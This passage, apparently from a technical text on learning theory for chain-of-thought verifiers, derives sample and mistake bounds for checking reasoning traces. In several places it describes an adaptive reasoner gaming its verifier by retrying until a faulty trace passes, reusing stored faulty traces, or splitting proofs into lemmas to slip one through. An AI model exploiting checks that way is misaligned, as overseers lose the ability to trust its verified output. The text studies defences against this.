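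The number of problems needed follows from the proof for simple verifiers, with problems in place of traces. A verifier now counts as "bad" if it gets at least one example wrong on more than a share ε of the problems from D. The same union bound then gives the same formula,

m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where m is the number of problems. The stronger guarantee therefore requires no more training problems, but it does require much more information about each one. If Σ is the set of possible steps, a single problem can produce up to kT|Σ| labeled prefixes. For an infinite class with VC dimension d, Balcan and colleagues prove a bound of

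O((1/ε)(d log(kT|Σ|) + log(1/δ)))

problems.

The four-state puzzle has only one problem, getting from S to G, and one correct solution, S-A-B-G. The tree labels the solution's three moves YES and six other moves NO: S to B, S to G, A to S, A to G, B to S and B to A. The shortcut from A to G now has a label, although no reasoner has proposed it. Training on traces from D left 256 verifiers, but these nine labels leave only the eight sound ones.

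### Rejecting the trace or rejecting the step

A verifier is sound overall if it outputs NO somewhere on each faulty trace, and sound stepwise if it outputs NO at the first step that leaves the tree. Training on the labels above teaches the verifier to be sound stepwise, which is the stronger property. A verifier that outputs YES until the last step, and only then compares the whole trace with the gold solutions, is sound overall but not stepwise.

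Overall soundness is enough to keep faulty traces out of the loop's output. But the step-by-step loop never removes an accepted step from the prefix. A verifier that is sound only overall can accept a wrong first step, after which the loop uses up its tries on a continuation that can't succeed and returns "I don't know". With a stepwise sound verifier, the loop never leaves the tree.

With stepwise soundness, the verifier alone is also enough to construct the solution. If a problem has one gold trace and the verifier is right about every example from the problem's tree, it outputs YES only for the gold step at each position. The step-by-step search from the section on feedback then finds the gold trace in at most T|Σ| calls. The verifier that checks only at the end would not guide this search.

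Conversely, anyone who can generate the single gold trace can check another trace by comparing the two. So when there is one gold trace and a finite set of steps, Balcan and colleagues conclude that learning a trustable verifier is equivalent to learning to generate the solution, which is the problem that Joshi, Vardi and colleagues analyzed. Balcan and colleagues call this equivalence surprising because people usually expect checking a proof to be easier than finding one. But this verifier also rejects logically correct steps that don't lead to the gold solution, so it can be used to find that solution.

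The equivalence has little practical use for free text. If a step has 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible steps, and no search can try them all. Constructing the NO examples is impossible for the same reason.

The difficulty is checking whether a candidate verifier accepts any of the 10²⁵⁰ steps it should reject. This is easy if the verifier is a list of permitted moves, but generally infeasible if it is a large neural network. Checking a random sample of wrong steps would give only the simple kind of guarantee, which covers steps like the sampled ones. The number of training problems is not the obstacle, because it doesn't depend on |Σ| for a finite H, and |Σ| appears only inside a logarithm in the VC bound.

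Treating each token as a step would make the list finite in practice. A 1,000-token solution has about 100 million one-token deviations. But the gold set would then have to contain every acceptable wording of every solution, so k would no longer be small.

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues avoid the enumeration by labeling only the steps that a reasoner proposes during training. A proposed prefix gets a YES if some gold trace begins with it, and a NO otherwise. This labeling still requires a complete list of gold traces for each training problem, and the examples now depend on which reasoner proposed the steps.

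### Training on one correct solution per problem

Most problems have too many correct solutions to list. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that correct solutions to an olympiad problem can differ in approach, details, word choice, spacing and punctuation. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a second kind of gold-standard reasoner, which supplies one random correct trace for each training problem. The learner can no longer label deviations from that trace NO, because a deviation may begin another correct solution, so it has to learn from correct examples only.

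They also relax the goal. On all but a fraction ε of problems, the verifier must still reject every faulty trace, but it now has to accept only a fraction 1 − η of the correct ones, weighted by how often the gold-standard reasoner produces each trace.

The learning rule has two parts:

1. Discard every verifier in H that rejects a training trace.
2. Accept a new trace only if all the remaining verifiers accept it.

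The rule never discards the true verifier, because the true verifier accepts every correct trace. The true verifier therefore accepts any trace that the rule accepts, so the rule makes no false acceptances on any problem, including problems that D never produces, regardless of how much training data there was. Training data only reduce false rejections. With no data, the rule would accept only the traces that every verifier in H accepts, which may be none.

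To see how much data this takes, note that the combined verifier depends only on which members of H remain. H has 2^|H| subsets, so there are at most 2^|H| possible combined verifiers. The one that the rule outputs always accepts all m training traces. But a combined verifier that rejects more than a share r of correct traces would accept m random ones with probability at most e^(−rm). By the union bound, the chance that the rule outputs such a verifier is at most 2^|H|·e^(−rm), which is δ when

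r = (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

If the output rejected more than a share η of the correct traces on more than a share ε of problems, its overall rejection rate would be above ηε. It is therefore enough to make r equal to ηε, which takes

m = (1/(ηε))(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

problems, with one solution each.

This formula contains |H| instead of the ln|H| in the earlier ones. For 1,000 candidate verifiers, with ε and η both 0.1 and δ at 0.05, it gives a sample size of about 69,600 problems. When each problem came with all its correct solutions, 100 problems were enough, and the verifier accepted all the correct traces instead of 90%.

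### Why correct examples can reveal so little

No learning rule can remove the dependence on |H| in general. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a class of verifiers that differ only in which block of traces they reject.

Suppose we divide all possible traces for a single problem into 1,000 equal blocks. Verifier 1 rejects every trace in block 1 and accepts all others, verifier 2 does the same for block 2, and so on. One verifier, chosen at random, is the true one, so every trace in its block is faulty and every trace in the other 999 blocks is correct.

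A training trace shows that its block is correct, but not which of the other blocks is faulty. After 250 training traces, at least 750 blocks remain unseen, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct traces must accept at least one trace from each of at least 250 unseen blocks. The faulty block is among them with probability at least 250/750, or one in three. So with 250 examples, or |H|/4, no learner can be reliably sound while accepting half of the correct traces.

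The intersection rule accepts only the blocks it has seen and needs about 690 examples to cover half of the correct blocks, so on this class it is within a factor of three of the lower bound. The figure of 69,600 is much higher because it applies to any class of 1,000 verifiers, the guarantee is spread over many problems, and the verifier must accept 90% of correct traces.

A learner that must output one of the original 1,000 verifiers does even worse, because only the true one is sound. After 500 examples, it has at best a 1 in 500 chance of picking the true verifier. This limit applies to a developer who wants to deploy just one model from a collection.

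The same class is extremely easy for simple verification. If D draws evenly from all the blocks, a wrong candidate errs on only two of them, the faulty block that it accepts and the correct block that it rejects, so its error rate is 0.2%. A developer could pick any of the 1,000 verifiers without training and expect an excellent test score, but a reasoner whose retries reached the faulty block would almost certainly get a faulty trace accepted.

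One labeled mistake would solve the problem, since a single faulty trace identifies the faulty block. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, find a similar contrast. In their model, a detector sees more and more correct statements and must eventually decide whether a language model ever produces an incorrect one. For most collections of possible truths, no detector can do this from correct statements alone. If the detector also sees incorrect statements, labeled as such, it can succeed for every countable collection. Their result concerns success after some unknown finite time, so it doesn't give a number of examples. (The lower bound for trustable verifiers led Balcan and colleagues to a different approach in *Verify to Amplify*, where the verifier learns from its mistakes as it goes.)

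Learning theorists have studied learning from positive examples since the 1980s, and they know it is possible exactly when the class of all finite intersections of members of H has a finite VC dimension (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026, *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*). In the block example, H has a VC dimension of only 1. But we can reject any chosen set of blocks by intersecting members of H, so the class of intersections has a VC dimension of 1,000.

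Ben-David and colleagues then require the learner to output a member of H. Some classes become impossible to learn, and others can be learned only if the learner chooses at random. The random choice makes any particular input outside the region known to be correct unlikely to pass. This is enough for them because they measure error as an average over inputs, but it would not be enough in a retry loop. Each verifier the learner might choose can still accept some faulty trace, and the reasoner can keep trying until it finds one.

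### Generating can be easier than verifying

Verifying and generating were equivalent when there was only one gold trace, but generating can be much easier when there are many. In the block example, a reasoner that has seen one correct solution can repeat it, while a trustable verifier needs hundreds of examples.

This advantage extends beyond a single problem. In their paper on demonstrations, Joshi and colleagues consider a learner that has a finite class of candidate rules for what counts as correct, sees one correct answer to each training question, and has to answer new questions. Their method's error rate is proportional to the logarithm of the class size divided by the number of examples, and does not depend on the number of correct answers per question. A generator can avoid doubtful cases because it needs only one correct answer, but a trustable verifier has to judge nearly all of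 those cases correctly because the reasoner may submit any of them.

Complete solution sets can also help a generator, at least when the class of candidate rules is infinite. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to every question. Under all but one of the rules, the correct answers are 1 and either 2 or 3, depending on the question. Under the remaining rule, the correct answers are always 2 and 3.

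Seeing all the correct answers to a single question shows the learner which kind of rule applies, and after that it can give the same answer every time and always be right. But a demonstrator might never use answer 1. The learner then sees only a mixture of 2s and 3s, which is consistent with both kinds of rule. However many demonstrations it sees, it can't tell whether answer 1 is safe, or whether 2 or 3 is correct on a new question.

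Hanneke and colleagues prove that if each question has at most ℓ correct answers, a class is learnable from single demonstrations exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its members are learnable from complete sets. Even when a class is learnable from single demonstrations, the number of examples needed can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, compared with roughly 1/ε for complete sets.

### Classes that contain their own intersections

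For some classes, learning from single correct solutions is much cheaper. A class is intersection-closed if, for any two verifiers in it, the verifier that accepts exactly what both accept is also in the class. The combined verifier in the intersection rule is then always a member of H. The union bound has to cover only |H| possible outputs instead of 2^|H|, and the requirement falls to

m = (1/(ηε))(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

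With ε and η at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the three cases compare as follows:

| Gold traces per training problem | Problems for 1,000 verifiers | Problems for a million verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 169 |
| One, any class | about 69,600 | about 69 million |
| One, intersection-closed class | 991 | 1,682 |

In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, there are n axioms, and each verifier accepts the traces that use only axioms from one subset. If one verifier permits axioms 1, 2 and 3 and another permits 2, 3 and 4, their intersection permits 2 and 3, which is also one of the subsets. With 20 axioms there are about a million verifiers, but the formula for closed classes gives only 1,686 problems. In effect, the rule lists the axioms that have appeared in correct solutions and rejects any trace that uses another one.

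The intersection rule also applies to the puzzles, because each verifier is a set of permitted moves. There, the rule is the cautious learner, which permits only the moves it has seen in correct traces. That learner failed on the second version of the four-state puzzle, where A to G is legal, because D never produced S-A-G. A gold-standard reasoner that draws from all the correct solutions would sometimes produce S-A-G, and the learner would then permit the move from A to G. If the gold-standard reasoner never makes that move, the learner keeps rejecting a correct solution, but this isn't an error under the guarantee.

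Infinite classes can also be intersection-closed. The class of interval verifiers is one example, because the overlap of two intervals is either an interval or empty. Learning an intersection-closed class with VC dimension d requires O((1/(ηε))(d + log(1/δ))) problems, regardless of the length of the traces.

Many natural classes are not closed under intersection. If H is a collection of 1,000 language models, a verifier that accepts only the traces two of them both accept is usually not in H. Adding all the intersections to H doesn't help, because the enlarged class can have as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693, which brings the requirement back to about 69,600.

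The problem is more serious for linear rules. Suppose a verifier computes two numbers from a trace and accepts if a weighted sum of them is above a cut-off. It then accepts the points on one side of a straight line, and the class of such verifiers has a VC dimension of 3. Intersections of these regions include every convex polygon. Given any finite set of points on a circle, a convex polygon can contain any chosen subset and exclude the rest, so the intersections have infinite VC dimension. By the condition in Ben-David and colleagues, linear verifiers therefore can't be learned from correct examples alone, even if the goal is only a low average error rate.

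### Where the assumptions can fail

A trustable verifier learned from gold-standard trees is protected against any choice of trace, but not against any choice of problem. If a developer uses the loop only for problems that an ordinary model has failed to solve, and these make up a tenth of D, the failure rate on them can be ten times ε. A reasoner can also influence the problems by breaking a proof into lemmas and submitting each one as a new problem. It can then try different lemmas until the verifier accepts a faulty proof of one, so the bound of ε no longer holds. The intersection rule doesn't have this weakness because it is sound on every problem.

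Trustable verifiers can also reject good reasoning. Suppose the only gold solution to √(y − 1) = 4 starts by squaring both sides. Substituting z for y − 1 first is valid, and restating the equation is harmless, but the tree labels both steps NO. This standard is stricter than the local validity used in the first section, because each step must be the next step of a gold solution. A reasoner that rarely writes in the gold style will often end with "I don't know".

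This stricter standard can conflict with realizability. Suppose the puzzle also allows the move from A to S, and there are two problems, getting from S to G and getting from A to S. If the gold solutions are the shortest ones, the first problem's tree labels the move from A to S as NO and the second problem's tree labels it YES. No set of permitted moves fits both labels, even though the class contains the exact rules of the puzzle. The learner would need verifiers whose output on a move depends on the goal.

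For the case where no verifier in H is perfect, Balcan and colleagues prove that learning from trees gives a failure rate within ε of the lowest in H, the same kind of guarantee they prove for simple verifiers. But that lowest rate may be high, because a single wrong verdict anywhere in a problem's tree counts as a failure. A verifier with an independent 0.1% chance of accepting each wrong step would fail on about 16% of problems with 180 NO examples, and on practically all problems with 10,000. A reasoner might not find every such fault, but the guarantee must also hold for one that does.

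The intersection rule depends even more heavily on a perfect verifier. If the candidates are language models that share faults, requiring them all to agree won't catch those faults. At least six of Iyengar's eight judges accepted the same third of the wrong answers, which suggests that this is a realistic concern. A single faulty gold trace is also enough to make the rule discard the true verifier. With 69,600 training traces, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about seven faulty traces.

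In the worst case, the training traces eliminate every verifier in H. The condition that all remaining verifiers accept is then true of any trace, so the rule as written accepts everything. A developer would have to add an instruction to reject every trace when no verifiers are left.

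## Verifiers that keep learning from their mistakes

In the example with 1,000 blocks of traces, a learner could see hundreds of correct solutions and still not know which block was faulty. A single labeled mistake would have identified the block, but the learner had to finish training on correct examples before anyone used it. In *Verify to Amplify* (originally titled *Online Learnability of Chain-of-Thought Verifiers*), Balcan and colleagues study a verifier that keeps learning during use, with an oracle correcting it after each trace. They bound the total number of mistakes the verifier can ever make, rather than its error rate.

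### A bound that needs no distribution

The verifier works in rounds:

1. A problem and a trace arrive. They can come from anywhere, including an adversary who knows how the verifier learns and has seen all its earlier answers.
2. The verifier outputs the position of the first faulty step, or ∞ if it accepts the whole trace.
3. The oracle reveals the true position, or ∞ if the trace is correct.
4. The verifier updates.

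A round contains at most one mistake, however long the trace is. The mistake is a false acceptance if the answer is too late and a false rejection if it is too early. The only restriction on the adversary is realizability, which means that some verifier in H must agree with everything the oracle reveals.

A mistake bound is a limit on the total number of mistakes a learner can make on any such sequence. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analyzed learners by their mistake bounds and pointed out that an adversary may choose both the examples and their order.

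A fixed verifier never corrects its faults. If it permits the shortcut from A to G, it will do so every time that move appears, so only an assumption about the distribution of future traces can limit the number of false acceptances. A verifier that updates corrects a fault the first time it causes a mistake. Each mistake rules out at least one candidate in H, so if H is finite, the total number of mistakes is limited no matter which traces arrive.

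This covers any reasoner, however much it adapts, including one that stores past problems or trains against the verifier. Once a reasoner has stored S-A-G as a trace that passes, it can get S-A-G past a fixed verifier on every run. With a verifier that keeps learning, the oracle labels the first S-A-G and the verifier discards every candidate that permits the move from A to G, so S-A-G no longer passes.

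However, the bound doesn't specify when the mistakes will happen. As Littlestone notes, an adversary could repeat one example any number of times before presenting a new one the learner can't yet handle. A million rounds without a mistake are therefore no evidence about the next trace, unless we assume it resembles the earlier ones.

### Majority vote and unanimity

When H is finite, the verifier can learn simply by keeping a list of the candidates that have agreed with the oracle so far and letting them vote. It goes through the trace step by step and flags the first step that a majority doesn't accept. When it makes a mistake, at least half the candidates on the list are wrong too, and it removes them. The true verifier always stays on the list. After M mistakes, the list has at most |H|/2ᴹ members and at least one, so M is at most log₂|H|.

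The bound is 12 mistakes for the four-state puzzle, which has 4,096 verifiers. It is 9 for 1,000 candidate verifiers and 19 for a million, no matter how many problems the loop runs for. But the bound covers false acceptances and false rejections together, and for some classes of verifiers all the mistakes could be false acceptances.

To rule out false acceptances, the verifier can use the intersection rule from the previous section and accept a step only if every candidate on the list accepts it. It now also learns from its false rejections. Each false rejection removes at least one candidate, because at least one must have rejected the correct step. The verifier therefore makes at most |H| − 1 false rejections, which is 4,095 for a class the size of the puzzle's.

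In the puzzle, majority vote and the unanimity rule give the same verdicts. A label settles the verdict on particular moves and leaves the others open, so exactly half the remaining candidates permit any move that has no label yet. Both rules reject such a move because half is less than a majority.

Both amount to the cautious learner from the earlier sections. It makes at most one false rejection per legal move, or three under the original rules. If the move from A to G is legal, the learner rejects S-A-G once, the oracle corrects it, and it accepts the move from then on.

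### What one false acceptance can buy

A verifier that must be perfectly sound does much worse on other classes. If each of the 1,000 blocks in the earlier example contains a single one-step trace, or item, then each of the 1,000 verifiers rejects exactly one item.

A verifier that must never accept the faulty item has to reject every new item until it knows which one is faulty. An adversary can present all 999 correct items first and cause 999 false rejections. The verifier would still make about 500 false rejections on average if the items came in random order, so the adversary isn't the main problem.

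If the verifier is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept everything until the oracle marks an item as faulty, which identifies the true verifier. It then makes one mistake in total, 998 fewer than before.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more harm a false acceptance does than a false rejection. Balcan and colleagues therefore leave the choice to the developer, who sets a soundness budget, k. The verifier may make at most k false acceptances over its lifetime, and within that limit it should make as few total mistakes as possible.

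The idea goes back to work on learners that may answer "I don't know". *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) showed that a learner choosing among |H| candidates may need to give that answer |H| − 1 times if it must never be wrong, but only about √(2|H|) times if it is allowed one mistake. With 1,000 candidates, the number falls from 999 to about 45.

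A slightly weaker version of their method shows why. The learner follows the majority if fewer than √|H| candidates disagree with it, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" removes at least √|H| candidates, so the learner says it at most √|H| times before its first mistake. A mistake leaves fewer than √|H| candidates, and the learner can then finish cautiously, saying "I don't know" at most √|H| more times. The total is at most 2√|H| "I don't know" answers, or about 63 for 1,000 candidates.

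Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to try every floor in turn, but with two you can skip floors, because if the first egg breaks, you can use the second to search just the floors you skipped since the last safe drop.

### Mistake trees

To find the best possible result for a given class and budget, Balcan and colleagues describe the adversary's plan as a tree. Each node is a question, made up of a problem and a prefix whose steps before the last are all correct. Two edges lead down from each node, labeled YES and NO for the possible true verdicts on the last step. The adversary starts at the top, and after each answer from the verifier, it declares the opposite to be true and follows that edge to the next question.

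The verifier is therefore wrong at every node. A NO edge means it accepted a faulty step, and a YES edge means it rejected a correct one. To keep the adversary's verdicts consistent, every path from top to bottom must have a verifier in H that gives exactly the verdicts along it.

Take the single-item class with only four items. The adversary asks about items 1, 2 and 3 in order and stops after the first true NO. The tree has four paths:

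| True verdicts along the path | Faulty item | False acceptances | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| YES, NO | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| YES, YES, NO | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| YES, YES, YES | 4 | 0 | 3 |

A verifier with no budget can only take the last path, where it makes three mistakes. With a budget of one, it can accept item 1 and make only one mistake.

A tree is (k, m)-difficult if every path with at most k NO edges has at least m edges. The soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension of H with budget k is the largest m for which a (k, m)-difficult tree exists, or infinity if there is no largest m. For four single-item verifiers, the dimension is 3 when k is 0 and 1 when k is 1 or more. The ordinary Littlestone dimension, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, is the greatest depth of a tree whose paths all have the same length.

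The dimension is a lower bound on the number of mistakes. Suppose a verifier guarantees at most k false acceptances, and the adversary plays a (k, m)-difficult tree against it. The path they follow can have at most k NO edges, so it has at least m edges, and each edge is a mistake. This argument applies to deterministic verifiers, whose answers the adversary can predict. Randomness can't help a verifier that is allowed no false acceptances (k = 0), because accepting a doubtful step with any positive probability risks one.

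Counting paths gives a limit for any finite class. Cut each path of a (k, m)-difficult tree at its m-th edge or at its (k + 1)-th NO, whichever comes first. Each of the shortened paths needs its own verifier, and there is one for every way of placing up to k + 1 NOs among m positions. So

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) ≤ |H|,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i positions out of m. For 1,000 verifiers, this limits the dimension to 999 with no budget, 44 with a budget of one, 18 with two, and 12 with three. From a budget of seven onward the limit is 9, the same as for majority vote. Most of the saving therefore comes from the first false acceptance.

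### The prediction rule

Balcan and colleagues also give a rule that never makes more mistakes than the dimension, so the lower bound is exact. The verifier keeps its list of candidates that agree with the oracle so far, and its remaining budget k. If all the candidates agree on a step, it follows them. If they disagree, it proceeds as follows:

1. If k is 0, reject the step.
2. Otherwise, compute the dimension, with budget k, of the candidates that accept the step. These are the ones that would remain if rejecting turned out to be wrong.
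3. Compute the dimension, with budget k − 1, of the candidates that reject the step. These would remain if accepting turned out to be wrong, and the false acceptance would have used up one unit of budget.
4. Give the answer whose failure would leave the smaller dimension, and reject if they are equal.

With 1,000 single-item verifiers and a budget of one, the rule accepts a new item because wrongly rejecting it would leave 999 candidates, with a dimension of 1, whereas wrongly accepting it would leave only one, with a dimension of 0.

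The rule achieves the bound because, when the current dimension is m and the budget is at least one, at least one of the dimensions in steps 2 and 3 is below m, and the rule picks the answer that leaves the smaller dimension if that answer is wrong. If both dimensions were m or more, the adversary could make the disputed step the top of a new tree, with a (k, m)-difficult tree below its YES edge and a (k − 1, m)-difficult tree below its NO edge. Every path with at most k NO edges would then have at least m + 1 edges, so the current dimension would be at least m + 1, a contradiction.

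Each mistake thus lowers the dimension by at least one. A similar argument applies when the budget has run out, since the verifier then makes only false rejections. Once the dimension reaches 0, all the remaining candidates agree on everything and the verifier makes no more mistakes.

The rule accepts or rejects one step at a time. To check a whole trace, the verifier applies the rule to each prefix in order and flags the first step it rejects. After a mistake, it updates on only one prefix, either the one it wrongly rejected or the one that ends in the fault it missed. Each mistake on a trace therefore corresponds to exactly one mistake on a prefix, so the same bounds hold for traces of any length.

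This update uses only part of the oracle's answer. If the verifier wrongly flags step 3 and the true fault is at step 9, the answer also shows that steps 4 to 8 are valid, but the verifier learns only about step 3. Balcan and colleagues prove that using the rest of the answer couldn't improve the worst case, provided there is some step that every verifier in H rejects.

### How the trade-off depends on the class

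The value of a larger budget varies enormously. The table gives the greatest total number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic verifier:

| Verifier class | No false acceptances | At most one | At most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 12 possible moves | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,000 single-item verifiers | 999 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten stages, each with 100 options and one fault | 990 | 892 | 794 |
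| 30 items with 10 faults, plus 1,000 items with one fault | 1,019 | 21 | 21 |
| Hidden direction in three dimensions | no limit | no limit | 2 |

The first row assumes that problems can start and end at any state, so the adversary can ask about each of the 12 moves separately. The adversary can then force at least one mistake per move. The cautious learner makes no more than that, and none of its mistakes are false acceptances, so a larger budget does not reduce this number. The same is true of the larger puzzles, and Balcan and colleagues attribute the flat trade-off to these classes being intersection-closed.

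The ten-stage class could describe a travel plan in which flights, hotels and activities each need a different kind of check. One false acceptance reveals the fault at only one stage, so each unit of budget saves 98 mistakes until all ten faults are known.

In the fourth row, the verifier does best with a budget of one by treating the two groups differently. It rejects every doubtful item in the small group, which costs at most 20 false rejections, and accepts every doubtful item in the large group, which costs at most one false acceptance. A verifier that accepted every doubtful item in both groups would make only 11 mistakes, but they would all be false acceptances. The lowest total is therefore the wrong target if false acceptances do much more harm. (Balcan and colleagues use this class again when they compare ways of training the verifier.)

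The last row comes from a class in which the problem supplies some vectors and each step is a vector. A step is valid if it can be built by scaling and adding the supplied vectors and one hidden vector, v. For example, in two dimensions, if the problem supplies a vector along some line and the step points off that line, the step is valid exactly when v isn't on the line. So the adversary can test one line after another to see whether v lies on it.

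A perfectly sound verifier has to answer NO as long as v might be on the line. Each false rejection rules out only one of infinitely many lines, so there is no limit on the number of mistakes. But if the verifier wrongly answers YES, v must be on that line, which is enough information to avoid further mistakes. Allowing one false acceptance therefore reduces the maximum number of mistakes from unlimited to 1.

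In three dimensions, the adversary asks about planes instead, and a false acceptance only places v in a particular plane. That leaves the two-dimensional problem, which requires another false acceptance. In d dimensions, allowing fewer than d − 1 false acceptances leaves the total number of mistakes unlimited, while allowing d − 1 limits the total to d − 1. With ten dimensions, for example, allowing eight false acceptances gives no guarantee on false rejections, while allowing nine limits the total to nine mistakes.

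Some classes have no finite mistake bound at any budget. The dimension never falls below the ordinary Littlestone dimension, which can be infinite even for a class that is easy to learn from random traces. Interval verifiers are an example, with a VC dimension of only 2. Suppose the interval is known to start at 0 and end somewhere between 0 and 1. The adversary asks about 0.5, contradicts the verifier's answer, and then does the same with the midpoint of whichever half is still possible. Each mistake halves the range of possible endpoints but leaves infinitely many, so the adversary can continue indefinitely.

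Storing the endpoint as a 16-bit number would limit the mistakes to 16. Another way to limit them is to assume that no step comes too close to the boundary. Balcan and colleagues use an assumption of this kind to get a finite bound for linear verifiers.

### Unequal costs

A developer may prefer to weight each kind of mistake by its severity instead of setting a budget. Balcan and colleagues give each edge of the tree the weight of the corresponding mistake, and define a weighted dimension as the highest total weight that some tree imposes on every path. The prediction rule is the same, except that it adds the weight of the possible mistake to the dimension that would remain. For 1,000 single-item verifiers, the worst-case total is the weight of one false acceptance or of 999 false rejections, whichever is lower. The verifier should therefore accept new items even if a false acceptance has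 100 times the weight of a false rejection, and caution is better only when the ratio is above 999. For the hidden-direction class, the worst-case total is d − 1 times the higher of the two weights. This is finite for any positive weights, because the verifier can always make the false acceptances it needs, whereas a budget may forbid them.

Balcan and colleagues also consider a third kind of mistake, rejecting a faulty trace but flagging the wrong step. Suppose the only correct trace is a hidden sequence of 20 zeros and ones. If flagging the wrong step doesn't count as a mistake, the verifier can reject every trace until the correct one appears and make only one mistake. If it does count, an adversary can force at least ten mistakes. The flagged position matters in a retry loop where the reasoner revises the step that the verifier flagged.

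### Labels, computation and realizability

All of these guarantees depend on the oracle. The verifier needs to update only after a mistake, but finding the mistakes requires checking its verdicts. If a false acceptance goes unchecked, the verifier keeps the fault and the reasoner can exploit it again. For research mathematics, each check may take an expert hours or days, and the verifier is most useful when such checks are scarce. The bound also doesn't directly cover a verifier that stops learning, since the final version may still contain faults that no trace has triggered.

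Computation is another obstacle. With 1,000 language models as candidates, majority vote could take 20,000 model calls to check one twenty-step trace. A puzzle with 100 states has far too many candidates to poll, although the cautious learner avoids polling them by keeping a list of permitted moves. The optimal rule is even harder to compute because it needs the dimension of two sets of candidates for every disputed step. Balcan and colleagues describe their algorithms as mainly information-theoretic and leave efficient versions as an open problem. Sayedi and colleagues had the same problem with their general method, but found fast algorithms for two particular classes.

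The guarantees also assume that H contains a perfect verifier and that the oracle is never wrong. As with the intersection rule in the previous section, one incorrect label can permanently remove the true verifier, and if H contains no perfect verifier, the list can end up empty.

A small budget of false acceptances can be a serious problem even when H contains a nearly perfect verifier. Suppose H contains only one verifier, which accepts everything and is wrong about at most three items out of infinitely many. A learner that accepts everything except known faults makes at most three mistakes, all false acceptances. With a budget of two, the learner must eventually start rejecting doubtful items, and an adversary can then present correct ones forever for it to reject. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) uses the same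 construction for learners that can say "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues suggest that a theory for imperfect classes should count the unavoidable mistakes of each kind separately from those the learner adds, but they have not yet developed one.

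## Training the verifier on the retries it causes

A mistake bound holds only while an oracle keeps correcting the verifier. Most developers would rather collect labels during training and then use the verifier without an oracle. *Verify to Amplify* gives a way to do this. The developer runs the retry loop during training, so the verifier learns from the traces that its own verdicts cause, and then tests the whole loop on new problems.

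The method extends Littlestone's 1989 conversion, which turns a learner with a mistake bound into one with a low error rate on independent examples. The steps in a retry loop aren't independent, because each proposal can depend on earlier verdicts. But the problems are still independent, so Balcan and colleagues treat a complete run of the loop on one problem as a single example. D now supplies only the problems, since the loop generates the traces.

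### What the reasoner has to be able to do

A verifier can't help if the reasoner never proposes a correct step. Balcan and colleagues call a reasoner α-good on a problem if, after any correct prefix it produces, it proposes a correct next step with probability at least α. It is (α, γ)-good for D if it is α-good on at least a fraction γ of problems drawn from D.

Suppose α is 0.2 and a solution has 20 steps. Without a verifier, the reasoner's chance of producing a fully correct trace may be as low as 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁴. With a perfect verifier, it needs at most five tries per step on average, or 100 for the whole solution. Retrying whole traces could take about 10¹⁴ attempts.

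The loop needs a limit on tries, since some problems will be beyond the reasoner. For a single reasoner and a trace of L steps, the limit at each position is

(1/α) ln(L/δ),

rounded up, where δ is the acceptable chance of running out of tries on a problem the reasoner can solve. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 5 × ln 400, or 30 tries. The chance that all 30 fail at a given position is at most 0.8³⁰, or about 0.12%. Over 20 positions that adds up to about 2.5%, which is within the 5% allowed.

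The definition also covers reasoners whose proposals depend on past verdicts. Such a reasoner must have its α chance after every record of proposals and verdicts in which all the verdicts were right. Once the verifier makes a mistake, the reasoner may behave in any way. It might drop a good approach because the verifier wrongly rejected one step, and never propose anything useful again. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof already counts any problem on which the verifier makes a mistake as a possible failure.

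Several weak reasoners can work together. In each round they all propose a next step, and the first accepted proposal in a fixed order joins the prefix. The group is α-good if at each step at least one member, not necessarily the same one, has an α chance. One reasoner could supply the calculus in a proof, another the induction and a third the geometry, so the group could solve problems that no member could solve alone. With three reasoners, L/δ in the formula becomes 3L/δ, and the limit rises from 30 tries to 36 rounds of three proposals.

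### Training, testing and freezing

The procedure starts with a verifier that learns online, such as one that follows the prediction rule from the previous section.

1. Draw a problem from D and run the retry loop on it with the current verifier. Follow the verifier's verdicts even when they are wrong.
2. Have the oracle label the proposed steps. The reasoner sees only the verifier's verdicts, not these labels.
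3. If the loop completed a faulty trace, update the verifier on the first faulty step it accepted. If the loop ran out of tries, update it on one of its wrong verdicts, if there were any. If the loop completed a correct trace, change nothing.
4. Repeat this for all the training problems, and save each version of the verifier.
5. Run the loop with every saved version on a second set of problems, again drawn from D. Record how often each version lets a faulty trace through, and how often its false rejections end in "I don't know".
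6. Freeze a version for which both rates are low enough. If there isn't one, report failure.

After that, the loop runs with the frozen verifier and no oracle, and returns "I don't know" if it runs out of tries.

A training run continues past the verifier's first mistake, although stopping there would be simpler. After a false rejection, the reasoner may propose steps that it would not otherwise have proposed, and the verifier may accept a faulty one. This false acceptance is more harmful than the false rejection, and stopping early would hide it. If the run ends in a faulty trace, the verifier learns from the false acceptance.

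In the four-state puzzle, a reasoner that picks untried moves at random will eventually complete S-A-G during training. The loop thus supplies the example that was missing from D, and the oracle's label for it rules out the shortcut.

Steps 5 and 6 also deal with the circularity described in the section on feedback, where each retrained verifier produced a new distribution of revisions. Step 5 tests each version on the traces it causes, and step 6 freezes the version that passed, so the traces in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

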